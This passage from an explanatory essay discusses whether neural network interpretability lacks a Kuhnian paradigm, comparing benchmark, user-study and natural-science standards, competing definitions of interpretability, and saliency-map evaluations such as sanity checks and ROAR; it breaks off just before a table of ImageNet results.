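# Neural network interpretability as a field without an agreed paradigm: machine learning benchmarks, user studies and natural science

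## Kuhn's idea of a paradigm and the claim that interpretability has none

Neural network interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes and why it produces its outputs. It is needed because engineers write a training procedure, and that procedure produces the network from a large set of examples. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people decide how a model learns but not what it learns.

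In March 2020, a group at OpenAI led by Chris Olah compared interpretability to a science that has not yet found its first paradigm. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its smallest unit, the neuron, takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed function. In many image networks that function keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero:

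activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3, and b = 0, the sum is −2 and the neuron's output, called its activation, is 0. If the second weight were 3, the activation would be 4. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The first layer takes in pixels or text coded as numbers, and the last layer gives the answer. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the answers fit the examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

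The activations of one layer, listed in order, form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in that space. A direction gives each neuron a fixed multiplier, and the strength of the feature is the sum of the activations times their multipliers. If three neurons have activations (2, 0, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the strength is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The simplest direction is a single neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things rather than to one feature. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers still disagree about what exactly counts as a feature. A circuit is a set of features,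 together with the weights that connect them, that is said to carry out one identifiable computation.

One common tool is ablation, in which the researcher removes or replaces part of the network's activity, for example by setting a neuron to zero or to its average value, and checks how the output changes. If the network can no longer tell dogs from cats, the altered part was involved in that task.

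A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations. To find out whether a layer contains the length of a sentence, the researcher records the layer's activations for thousands of sentences, fits a weighted sum of them to the known lengths, and tests the fit on sentences not used in the fitting. Success shows that the information is present in the layer, but not that the rest of the network uses it, and Barez and colleagues warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from presence alone. Ablation, which removes part of the network, tests use more directly, though the damaged network may also go wrong for reasons unrelated to what the missing part normally does.

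### Paradigms, puzzles and crises

In *The Route to Normal Science*, the chapter of his book that introduces the word, Kuhn (1962) used "paradigm" for a scientific achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that was impressive enough to draw a lasting group of people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Kuhn meant a worked example, together with its law, applications and instruments, from which students learn how to do similar research. He also used the word more broadly for everything that a scientific community shares: its concepts, model solutions, methods and standards.

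According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, the worked example suggests new puzzles to a field and ways to attack them, and it supplies the standard for judging proposed solutions. The dispute over interpretability is mostly about that standard.

Kuhn called research inside an accepted paradigm normal science, and he likened it to solving puzzles. Someone doing a crossword assumes that an answer exists and that familiar methods will reach it, so failure is seen as the solver's fault. Much of this work is unglamorous, and Kuhn called it "mopping up". For example, Newton's theory implied that one constant fixes the strength of gravity everywhere, but it took a century for anyone to build an apparatus that could determine it, and physicists have been improving the value ever since. Kuhn still thought such work enormously productive, because people who don't need to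 argue over foundations can study a small part of nature in a depth nobody would otherwise attempt.

An anomaly is a result that violates what the paradigm has led scientists to expect. *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a later chapter, gives the example of Wilhelm Roentgen, who discovered X-rays in 1895 after noticing that a screen some distance from his shielded cathode-ray apparatus was glowing when it should not have been.

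Most anomalies do not upset received expectations in this way. For sixty years after Newton's original computation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee (the point of its orbit nearest the earth) was only half of the observed motion, yet hardly any physicist proposed giving up Newton's theory. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply it. Kuhn uses this example in *The Response to Crisis* to show how much discrepancy scientists can tolerate while continuing to work within a theory. A crisis begins when one or more anomalies go unresolved for so long that scientists lose confidence in the theory and start patching it, each in a different way. Chemistry was in crisis by the early 1770s, with nearly as many versions of the theory of phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire, as chemists working on gases. Some crises end when the old methods solve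 the problem after all, some when the profession leaves it for a later generation, and the rest when a new paradigm takes over.

### Electricity before Franklin

All of this assumes that a field already has a paradigm. Kuhn's fullest example of a field before its first paradigm was research on electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when nearly every important experimenter had a different view of what electricity was. They read one another's work and all ran real experiments.

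One early group held that attraction and the production of electricity by friction were the basic phenomena. It treated repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had recently discovered. Other experimenters took attraction and repulsion to be equally basic, but they too could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. A third group began from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, which made attraction and repulsion hard to explain. Each school treated the facts that the others explained best as side issues.

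The disagreement extended to which observations were worth recording. Bits of chaff fly towards a rubbed glass rod and then bounce off. Early writers on electricity almost never mentioned the bounce, because it looked mechanical to them and therefore irrelevant. Physical optics before Newton also lacked a common body of belief. Kuhn says that every writer in the field therefore "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations", chose supporting observations fairly freely, and wrote as much to answer rival schools as to explain nature.

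A success by one of the schools ended the stalemate. If electricity is a fluid, it should be possible to bottle it, and in the 1740s several people tried. They held a glass vial of water in one hand, touched the water to a conductor hanging from an electrostatic generator, took the vial away, touched the water with the free hand and got a severe shock. The theory behind the experiment was wrong in an important respect, since the jar does not store a fluid. The experiment worked only because the investigator was standing on the ground, which let the hand and body act as an outer conducting coat. Working this out produced the Leyden jar, the first device for storing electric charge, and Benjamin Franklin's explanation of it was the best argument for his theory. That theory still could not account for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies, but it was good enough to unite the field.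 Within a few decades experimenters could take its foundations for granted and concentrate on precise measurement.

Kuhn insisted that the members of the competing schools were scientists and made lasting discoveries, so calling a field such as interpretability pre-paradigmatic does not mean it is unscientific. The schools came to agree because of a striking solution to a problem that others recognised, without first settling definitions.

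### The claim of 2020

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay in the online journal *Distill*, mainly argues for studying image networks by looking at individual neurons and the weights between them, much as early microscopists looked at cells. In a section near the end, "Interpretability as a Natural Science", Olah and colleagues write that Kuhn's description of fields without a paradigm feels "eerily reminiscent" of their own field, and they credit Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, with pointing this out. They find no consensus on what the objects of study are, what methods to use, or how to evaluate results.

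The same essay gives some evidence that researchers disagreed about the objects of study. Some thought it almost trivially true that networks contain meaningful neurons. Others suspected that supposed object detectors were responding to texture or other local patterns, and the two sides often lacked the words to distinguish an object detector from a detector of a texture that happens to accompany the object. Barez and colleagues describe the many methods in use by then. Vision researchers made pictures of what individual units responded to. Language researchers trained probes, and between 2016 and 2019 they compiled a long catalogue of the information present in activations. Researchers also argued about whether the attention weights of language models, which set how much each word draws on the others, explained anything about the output.

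On the lack of definitions, Olah and colleagues quote Ian Goodfellow, the inventor of a well-known kind of image-generating network: "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions." The remark comes from *Ian Goodfellow*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, and is more hopeful in context. Goodfellow's model was differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy by Cynthia Dwork and her collaborators. Talk about privacy had been vague before the definition, and algorithms that provably satisfied it followed quickly. He thought a measurable concept of interpretability would be a huge leap forward even without a new algorithm. Starting with a definition is close to the opposite of the electrical story, in which a successful piece of research came first. Goodfellow's proposal also leans towards measurement, whereas *Zoom In* goes on to recommend a different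 remedy.

The essay uses "extraordinary science" more loosely than Kuhn did, for any science without a paradigm, whether the field never had one or lost it in a crisis. In *The Response to Crisis*, Kuhn uses the term only for the second case, though he adds that research in a crisis looks much like research before the first paradigm, except that the area of disagreement is narrower and better defined. Interpretability in 2020 had no common theory to lose, so only the comparison with pre-paradigm science applies.

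In the postscript to the second edition of his book, Kuhn withdrew the idea that early schools have no paradigms. He now held that every scientific community shares some, and that a mature one has a different type of paradigm, which identifies hard puzzles, gives clues to their solution and ensures that a clever enough practitioner will succeed. The 2020 claim is easier to defend in those terms. Interpretability researchers clearly had models and standards from their home disciplines, but none of these governed the field as a whole. Whether one has done so since is contested. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, were still asking philosophers to help clarify the field's concepts, and Barez and colleagues describe its scope and standards as still evolving.

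### Three standards of evidence

*Zoom In* names two common proposals for judging interpretability work and adds a third. It gives the first two about a sentence each, so the case for them needs more explanation.

People trained in deep learning are used to benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed task with a score, such as labelling the photographs in the ImageNet collection, on which anyone's system can compete. The best argument for scoring interpretability methods the same way is that people are poor judges of explanations. A picture can look convincing and have nothing to do with the computation, whereas any laboratory can recompute a score and check it. Researchers who disagree about what a feature is could also still compare results. A method succeeds by this standard if it outscores both its rivals and a trivial baseline, such as random guessing, on networks that its designers did not tune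 it for. However, scoring a method requires knowing the right answer beforehand or choosing a measurable stand-in for it, and for most networks nobody knows the right answer.

Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems, judge an explanation by its effect on the person who receives it. A doctor deciding whether to overrule a diagnostic model, for example, learns nothing from an explanation they cannot follow, even if it is correct in every detail. HCI researchers therefore test explanations in experiments with people. One group sees the explanation, a comparison group does not, and both try to predict the model's output on new cases, catch its errors or decide when to rely on it. The explanation succeeds if the first group does measurably better. Participants' liking for the explanation does not count as success, and the worst outcome is that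 they trust the model more without getting better at judging it.

The third standard, which Olah and colleagues favour, comes from natural science. Researchers study the network as a biologist studies an organism, and judge a statement about it by whether it is true. The essay describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. Suppose a researcher deletes the weights that connect it to the wheel features. If the description is right, wheels should now excite the neuron much less and windows about as much as before. If nothing changes, the description is wrong. An account succeeds when it keeps predicting the results of new interventions better than rival accounts do. For one family of neurons, the curve detectors, the essay offers seven separate lines of evidence. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) gives a stricter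 version, a definition by Ayonrinde and Jaburi that requires a valid mechanistic explanation to concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a continuous chain of causes and yield testable predictions.

An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, the rule "it calls anything with wheels a car" might help people predict a classifier's output quite well while being wrong about its mechanism. A correct account of a dozen neurons might survive every attempt to refute it without helping anyone predict what the whole network will do.

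### Why usefulness displaced truth

Olah and colleagues note that some earlier interpretability work had borrowed from natural science, but that this approach seemed less common by 2020. This is their impression of the field, without a count of papers behind it, and they offer one possible explanation. Networks are so complicated that it is very hard to say anything robustly true about the behaviour of a whole network, or even to formulate statements worth testing. It is easier to find out whether a method is useful, since researchers can run a benchmark or recruit participants without first settling what the network is doing. On this explanation, standards of evaluation drifted towards the usefulness of methods and away from the truth of claims.

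"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) responds to the lack of a paradigm by making smaller claims. A circuit may contain fewer than a dozen features, few enough to trace every weight, and anyone who understands it should be able to predict what will happen when a weight changes. For the smallest circuits, statements about behaviour become questions of mathematics. The paper concedes that such statements cover far less than the behaviour people want explained. Olah and his colleagues expect that, with sufficient effort, researchers could break statements about a whole model down into statements about its circuits, and that circuits might then serve as a foundation for the rest of interpretability. At the time, they had examples of circuits from vision models, but nobody had carried out that reduction for a whole network.

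## Attempts to define interpretability

In 1994, 25 years before Goodfellow asked for a definition, the French machine learning researcher Yves Kodratoff complained that comprehensibility was ill-defined and called on universities and industry to "find objective definitions of what comprehensibility is". He also announced a search for "probably approximate comprehensible learning", a play on probably approximately correct learning, a 1984 mathematical definition of what it means for a program to learn from examples. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) quote Kodratoff's appeal in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* and add that not much had changed since.

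Before deep learning, most researchers assumed that a model was interpretable if it was the right kind, such as a set of if-then rules or a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. They considered smaller rule sets and trees more interpretable, but Michael Pazzani objected in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. Deep learning made this approach harder to sustain because the most accurate models were no longer rules or trees.

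### Lipton's motives and meanings

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noted that papers repeatedly called their models interpretable without defining the term. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined. After reviewing the literature, he concluded the latter.

He began with why people want interpretability. The usual test of a model compares its predictions with known right answers, so anyone who asks for an interpretation must want something this test doesn't measure. Many papers give trust as the reason, but trust may mean confidence that the model is accurate, in which case an accuracy score is enough. It may also mean feeling at ease with the model, or knowing that it fails only where people would fail too. Other researchers hope to find causes, for example by using a lung cancer model to suggest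 hypotheses that scientists can test. Some want to give a human decision-maker more information, check a decision for discrimination, or know whether the model will still work when conditions change.

Lipton illustrates changing conditions with a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the data, because doctors treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have treated asthmatic patients less aggressively, and the prediction would have stopped being true.

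These motives don't all call for the same explanation. A diagnostic system that points to similar past cases may help a doctor without revealing how it reached its answer. Lipton therefore separated several properties that papers had all called interpretability. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Its training procedure is algorithmically transparent if, for instance, someone can prove that training will reach a single best solution. Lipton distinguished these three forms of transparency from post-hoc explanations, which are made after the fact and may inform people without showing how the model works. Examples include a sentence of justification, a picture of what a neuron responds to, and a list of similar cases.

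A comparison shows how the properties come apart. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that a hospital has one with 10,000 inputs. At five seconds for each multiplication and addition, a person would need almost fourteen hours to work out the prediction for a single patient. Now take a small neural network that receives a 1 from each of two smoke sensors when it goes off and a 0 when it doesn't:

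h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

If both sensors go off, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and the output is 0. If only one goes off, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is 1. If neither does, all three values are 0. So the output is 1 only when the sensors differ. A person can check all four cases in a minute, which makes the network far more simulatable than the linear model.

Decomposability depends on the details of the model. In the network, h₁ counts the sensors that have gone off and h₂ responds only when both have. In the linear model, a weight has a plain reading if its input is something like blood pressure. But Lipton notes that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well as networks do, and the weights on those inputs have no plain reading. Even a weight with a plain reading can mislead. The association between vaccination and the risk of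 flu may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

The linear model has greater algorithmic transparency because its training provably leads to one solution. Swapping the network's two hidden neurons, along with their weights, gives a different set of weights that produces exactly the same outputs, and no general proof guarantees that training will find either set. Lipton therefore rejected the common claim that linear models are simply more interpretable than neural networks.

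He was wary of post-hoc explanations. One system he describes trains a second model to imitate human players' explanations of their moves, and its explanations may sound plausible without describing what the first model did. People also give misleading explanations, as when a university hides discrimination by attributing its admissions decisions to "leadership". Some critics of the field argue that if society trusts human decisions, which nobody can trace through the brain, it has no reason to demand more of machines. *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) replies that hardly anyone who holds this view stops asking other people for their reasons. It argues that supporters and critics of interpretable models both fail to settle on a specific definition of interpretability.

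Lipton's modest remedy was to ask authors who claim transparency to say which kind and demonstrate it, and authors who offer post-hoc explanations to name an objective and give evidence that the explanations achieve it. This makes individual claims clearer, but it gives no way to compare methods with different objectives.

### Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels

A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed a way to make such comparisons in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system to people "in understandable terms", wording they adapted from a dictionary. This definition doesn't specify what "understandable" means, and they admitted that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive. They wanted experiments to establish what the definition means in practice.

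They also narrowed down when anyone needs interpretability. A machine that sorts letters by postcode doesn't need to be interpretable, since its mistakes do little harm or long use has shown that it works. The need comes from what they called incompleteness, meaning that the people who set the task could not write down everything they wanted. They distinguished this from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain a missile's position is, but nobody can calculate the effect of a kind of discrimination that nobody has thought of.

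Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that existing evaluations relied largely on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". A researcher would declare that a class of models was interpretable, such as linear models in which most weights are zero, and then report the best model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation instead.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its real users on their real task. For a system that gives homework hints, evaluators would measure whether students score better afterwards, and an important comparison is with human-written explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim take this level of evaluation from human-computer interaction and visualisation, where researchers expect evidence that a system works on the task it was built for.

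Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task, which makes it cheaper and allows more participants. In forward simulation, for example, participants see an input and an explanation and have to predict the model's output, even when that output is wrong. The test resembles a psychology experiment, where the researcher can control the difficulty of the task and the time allowed.

Functionally grounded evaluation needs no participants, because the researcher computes a proxy for explanation quality. A typical test checks whether a new method produces sparser models, with fewer non-zero weights, than existing methods. Benchmark researchers will find this level the most familiar. However, Doshi-Velez and Kim allow it mainly where experiments with people have already validated the proxy, so in their scheme the benchmark standard depends on the user-study standard.

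None of the levels belongs to natural science. Doshi-Velez and Kim list scientific understanding among the reasons for wanting explanations, but they don't include a separate test of whether an explanation correctly describes the network's mechanism. The false rule about wheels and cars could therefore still do well in forward simulation.

To connect their levels of evaluation, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with real tasks as rows and methods as columns. Each cell would record how well people did that task with that method, such as how much a decision tree with fewer than four levels helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under thirty. Statistical analysis of the table could then show which tasks need similar explanations. They conceded that the table would be expensive to fill, since each cell requires an experiment in a real application.

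Fürnkranz and colleagues tested rule length, a popular stand-in for interpretability. They collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people on rules from four domains and found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules. In two domains, people preferred longer ones. This counts against using brevity to measure how convincing an explanation is, but it is weaker evidence about comprehensibility, which they define separately. They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and shorter rules may still be better in that respect.

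### What people expect from an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim left open what makes an explanation good. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, thought social scientists already knew a good deal about this, and in 2019 he reviewed their findings for AI researchers. He defined interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and stressed that everyday explanations are contrastive, selected and social.

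Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. The applicant wants to know why it turned her down rather than approving her, so a good explanation is contrastive and points to what would have made the difference. It is also selected, because she expects one or two causes out of perhaps two hundred, and social, because the right choice of causes depends on who is asking. In an example from Fürnkranz and colleagues, a doctor who asks why a patient caught an infection may want to hear about the patient's medical condition, while the patient may want to hear about her own habits. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) draws similar conclusions from philosophy and cognitive science, and recommends interactive methods that make it easier for people to contest a decision.

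Miller and two co-authors had already argued in 2017 that AI researchers mostly build explanations for themselves rather than for the people meant to use them. The habit that Doshi-Velez and Kim criticised is an example, since a researcher who declares a class of models interpretable relies on their own sense of what is readable.

The argument is strongest for explanations addressed to the public. Selecting a few causes is less useful to a researcher who wants to know how a network works, because an explanation that gives two causes out of two hundred may satisfy the listener but fail when someone intervenes on one of the others. Lipton's warning also applies here, since designers who select whatever listeners find satisfying may end up with explanations that are plausible but false.

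### Krishnan's case against the word

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that the field needs the concept of interpretability. In "Against Interpretability" (2020), summarised in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, she objects that calling a model interpretable when people can understand it explains very little. The definition leaves open what it means to understand an algorithm, and whether people should understand the prediction, the inner workings or the justification for the prediction.

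She also distinguishes causes from justifications. If a person explains an answer by describing how their neurons fired, the description may be accurate, but it gives no reason to believe the answer. The same is true of describing the pathway an input triggers in a neural network. She argues that people want interpretability for the sake of other things, such as fairness or reliability, and that researchers should pursue those goals directly, by whatever means work best.

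Her point about justification applies well to a rejected applicant, who wants to know whether the decision was reasonable. But it is a weak objection to researchers such as Olah and colleagues, who want a causal explanation for its own sake.

History gives the argument from goals some support. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves observe that once researchers in fairness and privacy wrote down formal criteria, rigorous work flourished in those fields without any need for interpretability. Interpretability also doesn't achieve the goals by itself. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) says that it yields "clarity, not a guarantee", and points out that a model that never uses a sensitive attribute such as race can still be unfair, because harmless-looking inputs may together carry the same information.

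But pursuing a goal directly requires knowing what to measure. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) argues that fairness metrics always measure known attributes and so cannot catch a bias that nobody anticipated. Likewise, the pneumonia model would have passed an accuracy test on data similar to its own, because it was right about the asthmatic patients in that data. A check on asthma would have revealed the problem, but only someone who already suspected asthma would have run one. Someone who could read the model might have noticed the problem without that suspicion.

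*What is Interpretability?* accepts that problems with opaque systems may have other solutions, but argues that this is no reason to stop defining the term, especially while people keep confusing it with related ones. Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept. Her argument works where people can state and measure what they want. Where they can't, someone has to examine the model and needs a criterion for judging whether the findings are correct. Nothing in her argument or the replies to it shows that every discipline must use the same criterion.

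### A formal definition: inference equivariance

Kevin Murphy, who wrote a widely used machine learning textbook, said in 2023 that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. In 2025 a group around Pietro Barbiero of IBM Research proposed a mathematical definition. Like Lipton, and like Doshi-Velez and Kim, they began by saying that nobody had properly defined the term, much as the writers on optics whom Kuhn described each started again from the foundations.

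Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, present interpretability as a kind of Turing test, which judges a machine by its behaviour. In their account, a system is interpretable to a user who can interact with it and accurately forecast its outputs. In their example, Donald Duck has lost the manual for his thermostat, which has a wheel with eight positions and a display with unfamiliar numbers. By trial and error, he learns that position 4 means medium heat and that a reading of 2 means he will be comfortable. He can now reach the same conclusion in two ways. He can let the thermostat turn position 4 into a reading of 2 and translate that into "comfortable", or he can translate position 4 into "medium heat" and conclude for himself that he will be comfortable.

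Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turn this into a definition. Let m be the model, h the user's own way of reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

Inference equivariance means that the result is the same whether the model computes first and the translation follows, or the translation comes first and the user does the reasoning.

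The definition settles some old disputes. Interpretability is always relative to a user, so a mechanic may find an engine interpretable even if its driver doesn't. It also comes in degrees, since the two routes may agree for some inputs and not for others. When a post-hoc explanation uses a simpler substitute model, the definition requires the substitute to match the original and the user to match the substitute.

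The definition can be checked directly only for the smallest models. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible images of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels, and a computer that processed a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Barbiero and colleagues propose checking the model on a small set of concepts instead, such as "red" or "round". Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations. This works only if the concepts keep everything in the image that matters for the task.

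Barbiero and colleagues also require the translation τ to be sound, meaning that a word and its translation apply to the same objects. Without this restriction, τ could turn every output into "some answer", so the two routes would always agree and any model would satisfy the definition.

The group has since tightened the definition. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) call the ability to predict outputs "essential (but not enough)". They say the model should also discard information irrelevant to the task, use concepts that mean the same as the user's, and belong to a family of models the user can reason about. They illustrate the last condition with a probabilistic version of the rule that the smoke-sensor network computes. A researcher who can handle both weighted sums and a term like max(0, x₁ + x₂ −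 1) will be able to predict its output, but a student who can think only in weighted sums never will. They answer Murphy by arguing that a definition can be mathematically universal and still take the particular user into account.

A benchmark researcher could object that the definition gives no score until someone specifies the user and the translation. Two laboratories that assume different users may both be correct even if they rate the same network differently. Testing a sample of inputs would produce a score, but would not guarantee that it holds for the untested inputs.

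HCI researchers would object that h is a mathematical function, whereas people get tired, change their minds and learn as they go. The 2026 paper also takes the user's ways of reasoning as given, but discovering them is a large part of HCI research. The user may also need something other than prediction. For example, a doctor who could predict every output of a diagnostic model might still not know when to overrule it.

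Someone who holds the natural-science standard could object that the equation compares only inputs and outputs, so two networks that compute the same function by different mechanisms both pass or both fail. Barbiero and colleagues partly answer this by also requiring that users can follow what happens when the model's parameters change. One could also object to their requirement that a model's concepts match the user's. Biologists don't expect an organism's parts to have everyday names before anyone has studied it, and a network may well represent things people have no word for yet.

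## Saliency maps and the search for a score

While some researchers argued over definitions, others tried to measure explanations without first settling on one. They mostly tested saliency maps, images that highlight the input pixels a method scores as most important for a network's output. If a network labels a photograph "bird", the map might highlight the bird but not the branch it sits on. Researchers had no known correct maps to compare these against, so they needed another way to tell whether a map was accurate or just looked good.

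In 2018, two teams at Google Brain proposed tests for saliency maps. Been Kim, who had devised the three levels of evaluation with Finale Doshi-Velez, was on both teams. Ian Goodfellow was on one of them, and a year later he said that the field lacked the right definitions.

### Computing a saliency map

A classifier gives each class a score. Let S(x) be the score of the class in question for an image x. The simplest saliency map gives pixel i the value

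Eᵢ(x) = ∂S/∂xᵢ

The gradient for pixel i is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel becomes slightly brighter and the others stay the same. One backward pass computes the gradients for all pixels, using the same procedure that computes weight changes during training. The researcher then draws these values as an image, often without their minus signs.

Take a network with two input pixels:

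h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂)

S = 2h₁ − 3h₂

If x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 1, the score is 3. Brightening the first pixel slightly raises the score by twice that amount. Brightening the second pixel adds twice the amount through h₁ but subtracts three times the amount through h₂. The gradient map is therefore (2, −1).

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass by replacing any negative value that arrives at a max(0, …) neuron with zero. In the example, the −3 that arrives at h₂ becomes 0, and the map becomes (2, 2). On photographs this tends to give cleaner pictures, but here it hides that the second pixel lowers the score.

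Integrated gradients deals with a different problem. A pixel may have contributed a great deal to a score that has since stopped responding to it, in which case its gradient is close to zero. The method starts from a baseline image x̄, usually a black one, fades in the real image, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the change in the pixel:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

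Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). With a baseline of zeros, the gradient in the example is the same all along the path, so the map is (2 × 2, 1 × −1), or (4, −1). The values add up to 3, the difference between the scores of the image and the baseline. Researchers call this property completeness. Unlike a gradient, which describes small changes to the present image, integrated gradients divides up the difference between two scores.

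### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several saliency methods with an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. On the same photographs, the filter produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps, even though it does not use a network. Looking at a saliency map therefore could not establish that the map depended on the network.

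Their first test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. A map that explains what the network has learned should change a great deal as a result. In the main version, the researchers randomised the layers cumulatively from output to input and recomputed the map after each step. In another, they randomised one layer at a time. They used Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 steps, and smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothes).

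They used several similarity measures to compare the maps before and after. Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, and they computed it on both the signed values and the absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps, and another measure compares the directions of edges in the maps.

Gradient maps changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, and neither did those from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and GradCAM maps together. In a separate demonstration with a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones, Adebayo and colleagues could barely tell the guided backpropagation map of the trained network from the map of a completely random one.

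Integrated gradients was harder to classify. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several steps of randomisation. The rank correlation stayed high when the researchers ignored minus signs, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. One reason the outline stayed visible is that the method multiplies by the input. A white digit on a black background, for example, is still visible after being multiplied by random numbers.

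In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion MNIST training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7 and there was no real link between image and label to learn. They then trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The gradient and GradCAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit, which an observer could take for a sensible explanation. In the integrated gradients maps, many values changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained.

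These tests can disqualify a method, but passing them doesn't show that a map is correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that failing them is also doubtful evidence against a method. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit. A map for a random network may reasonably do so too, because even untrained networks respond to shapes. The two maps would then look alike even if the method worked correctly, so the choice of task confounds the comparison between trained and random networks.

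Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the right map should differ between a trained and a random network. In one, they placed two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient each highlighted just the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random one. Both methods passed the randomisation test on these tasks, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test gave no reason to prefer one over the other. Their evidence covers only two methods and consists mainly of example maps, so it relies on the visual inspection that Adebayo and colleagues had warned about. But Yona and Greenfeld knew where the relevant object was, which Adebayo and colleagues did not know in the same way for ordinary photographs.

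### Removing pixels and retraining

The other Google Brain test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), measures whether the highlighted pixels contain useful information. Deleting them and checking whether the network's accuracy falls is not enough to show this, because a photograph full of grey holes is unlike the images the network was trained on, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect is in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, dropped from 76.68% to about 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop occurred because the altered images were unlike those the original network was trained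 on.

ROAR therefore retrains the network after each removal. Hooker and colleagues compute a map for each training and test image, sort the pixels by importance, and replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest should lower accuracy more than removing pixels at random. They tested 18 methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, training five networks for each condition.

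These are the ImageNet results with 90% of the pixels removed:

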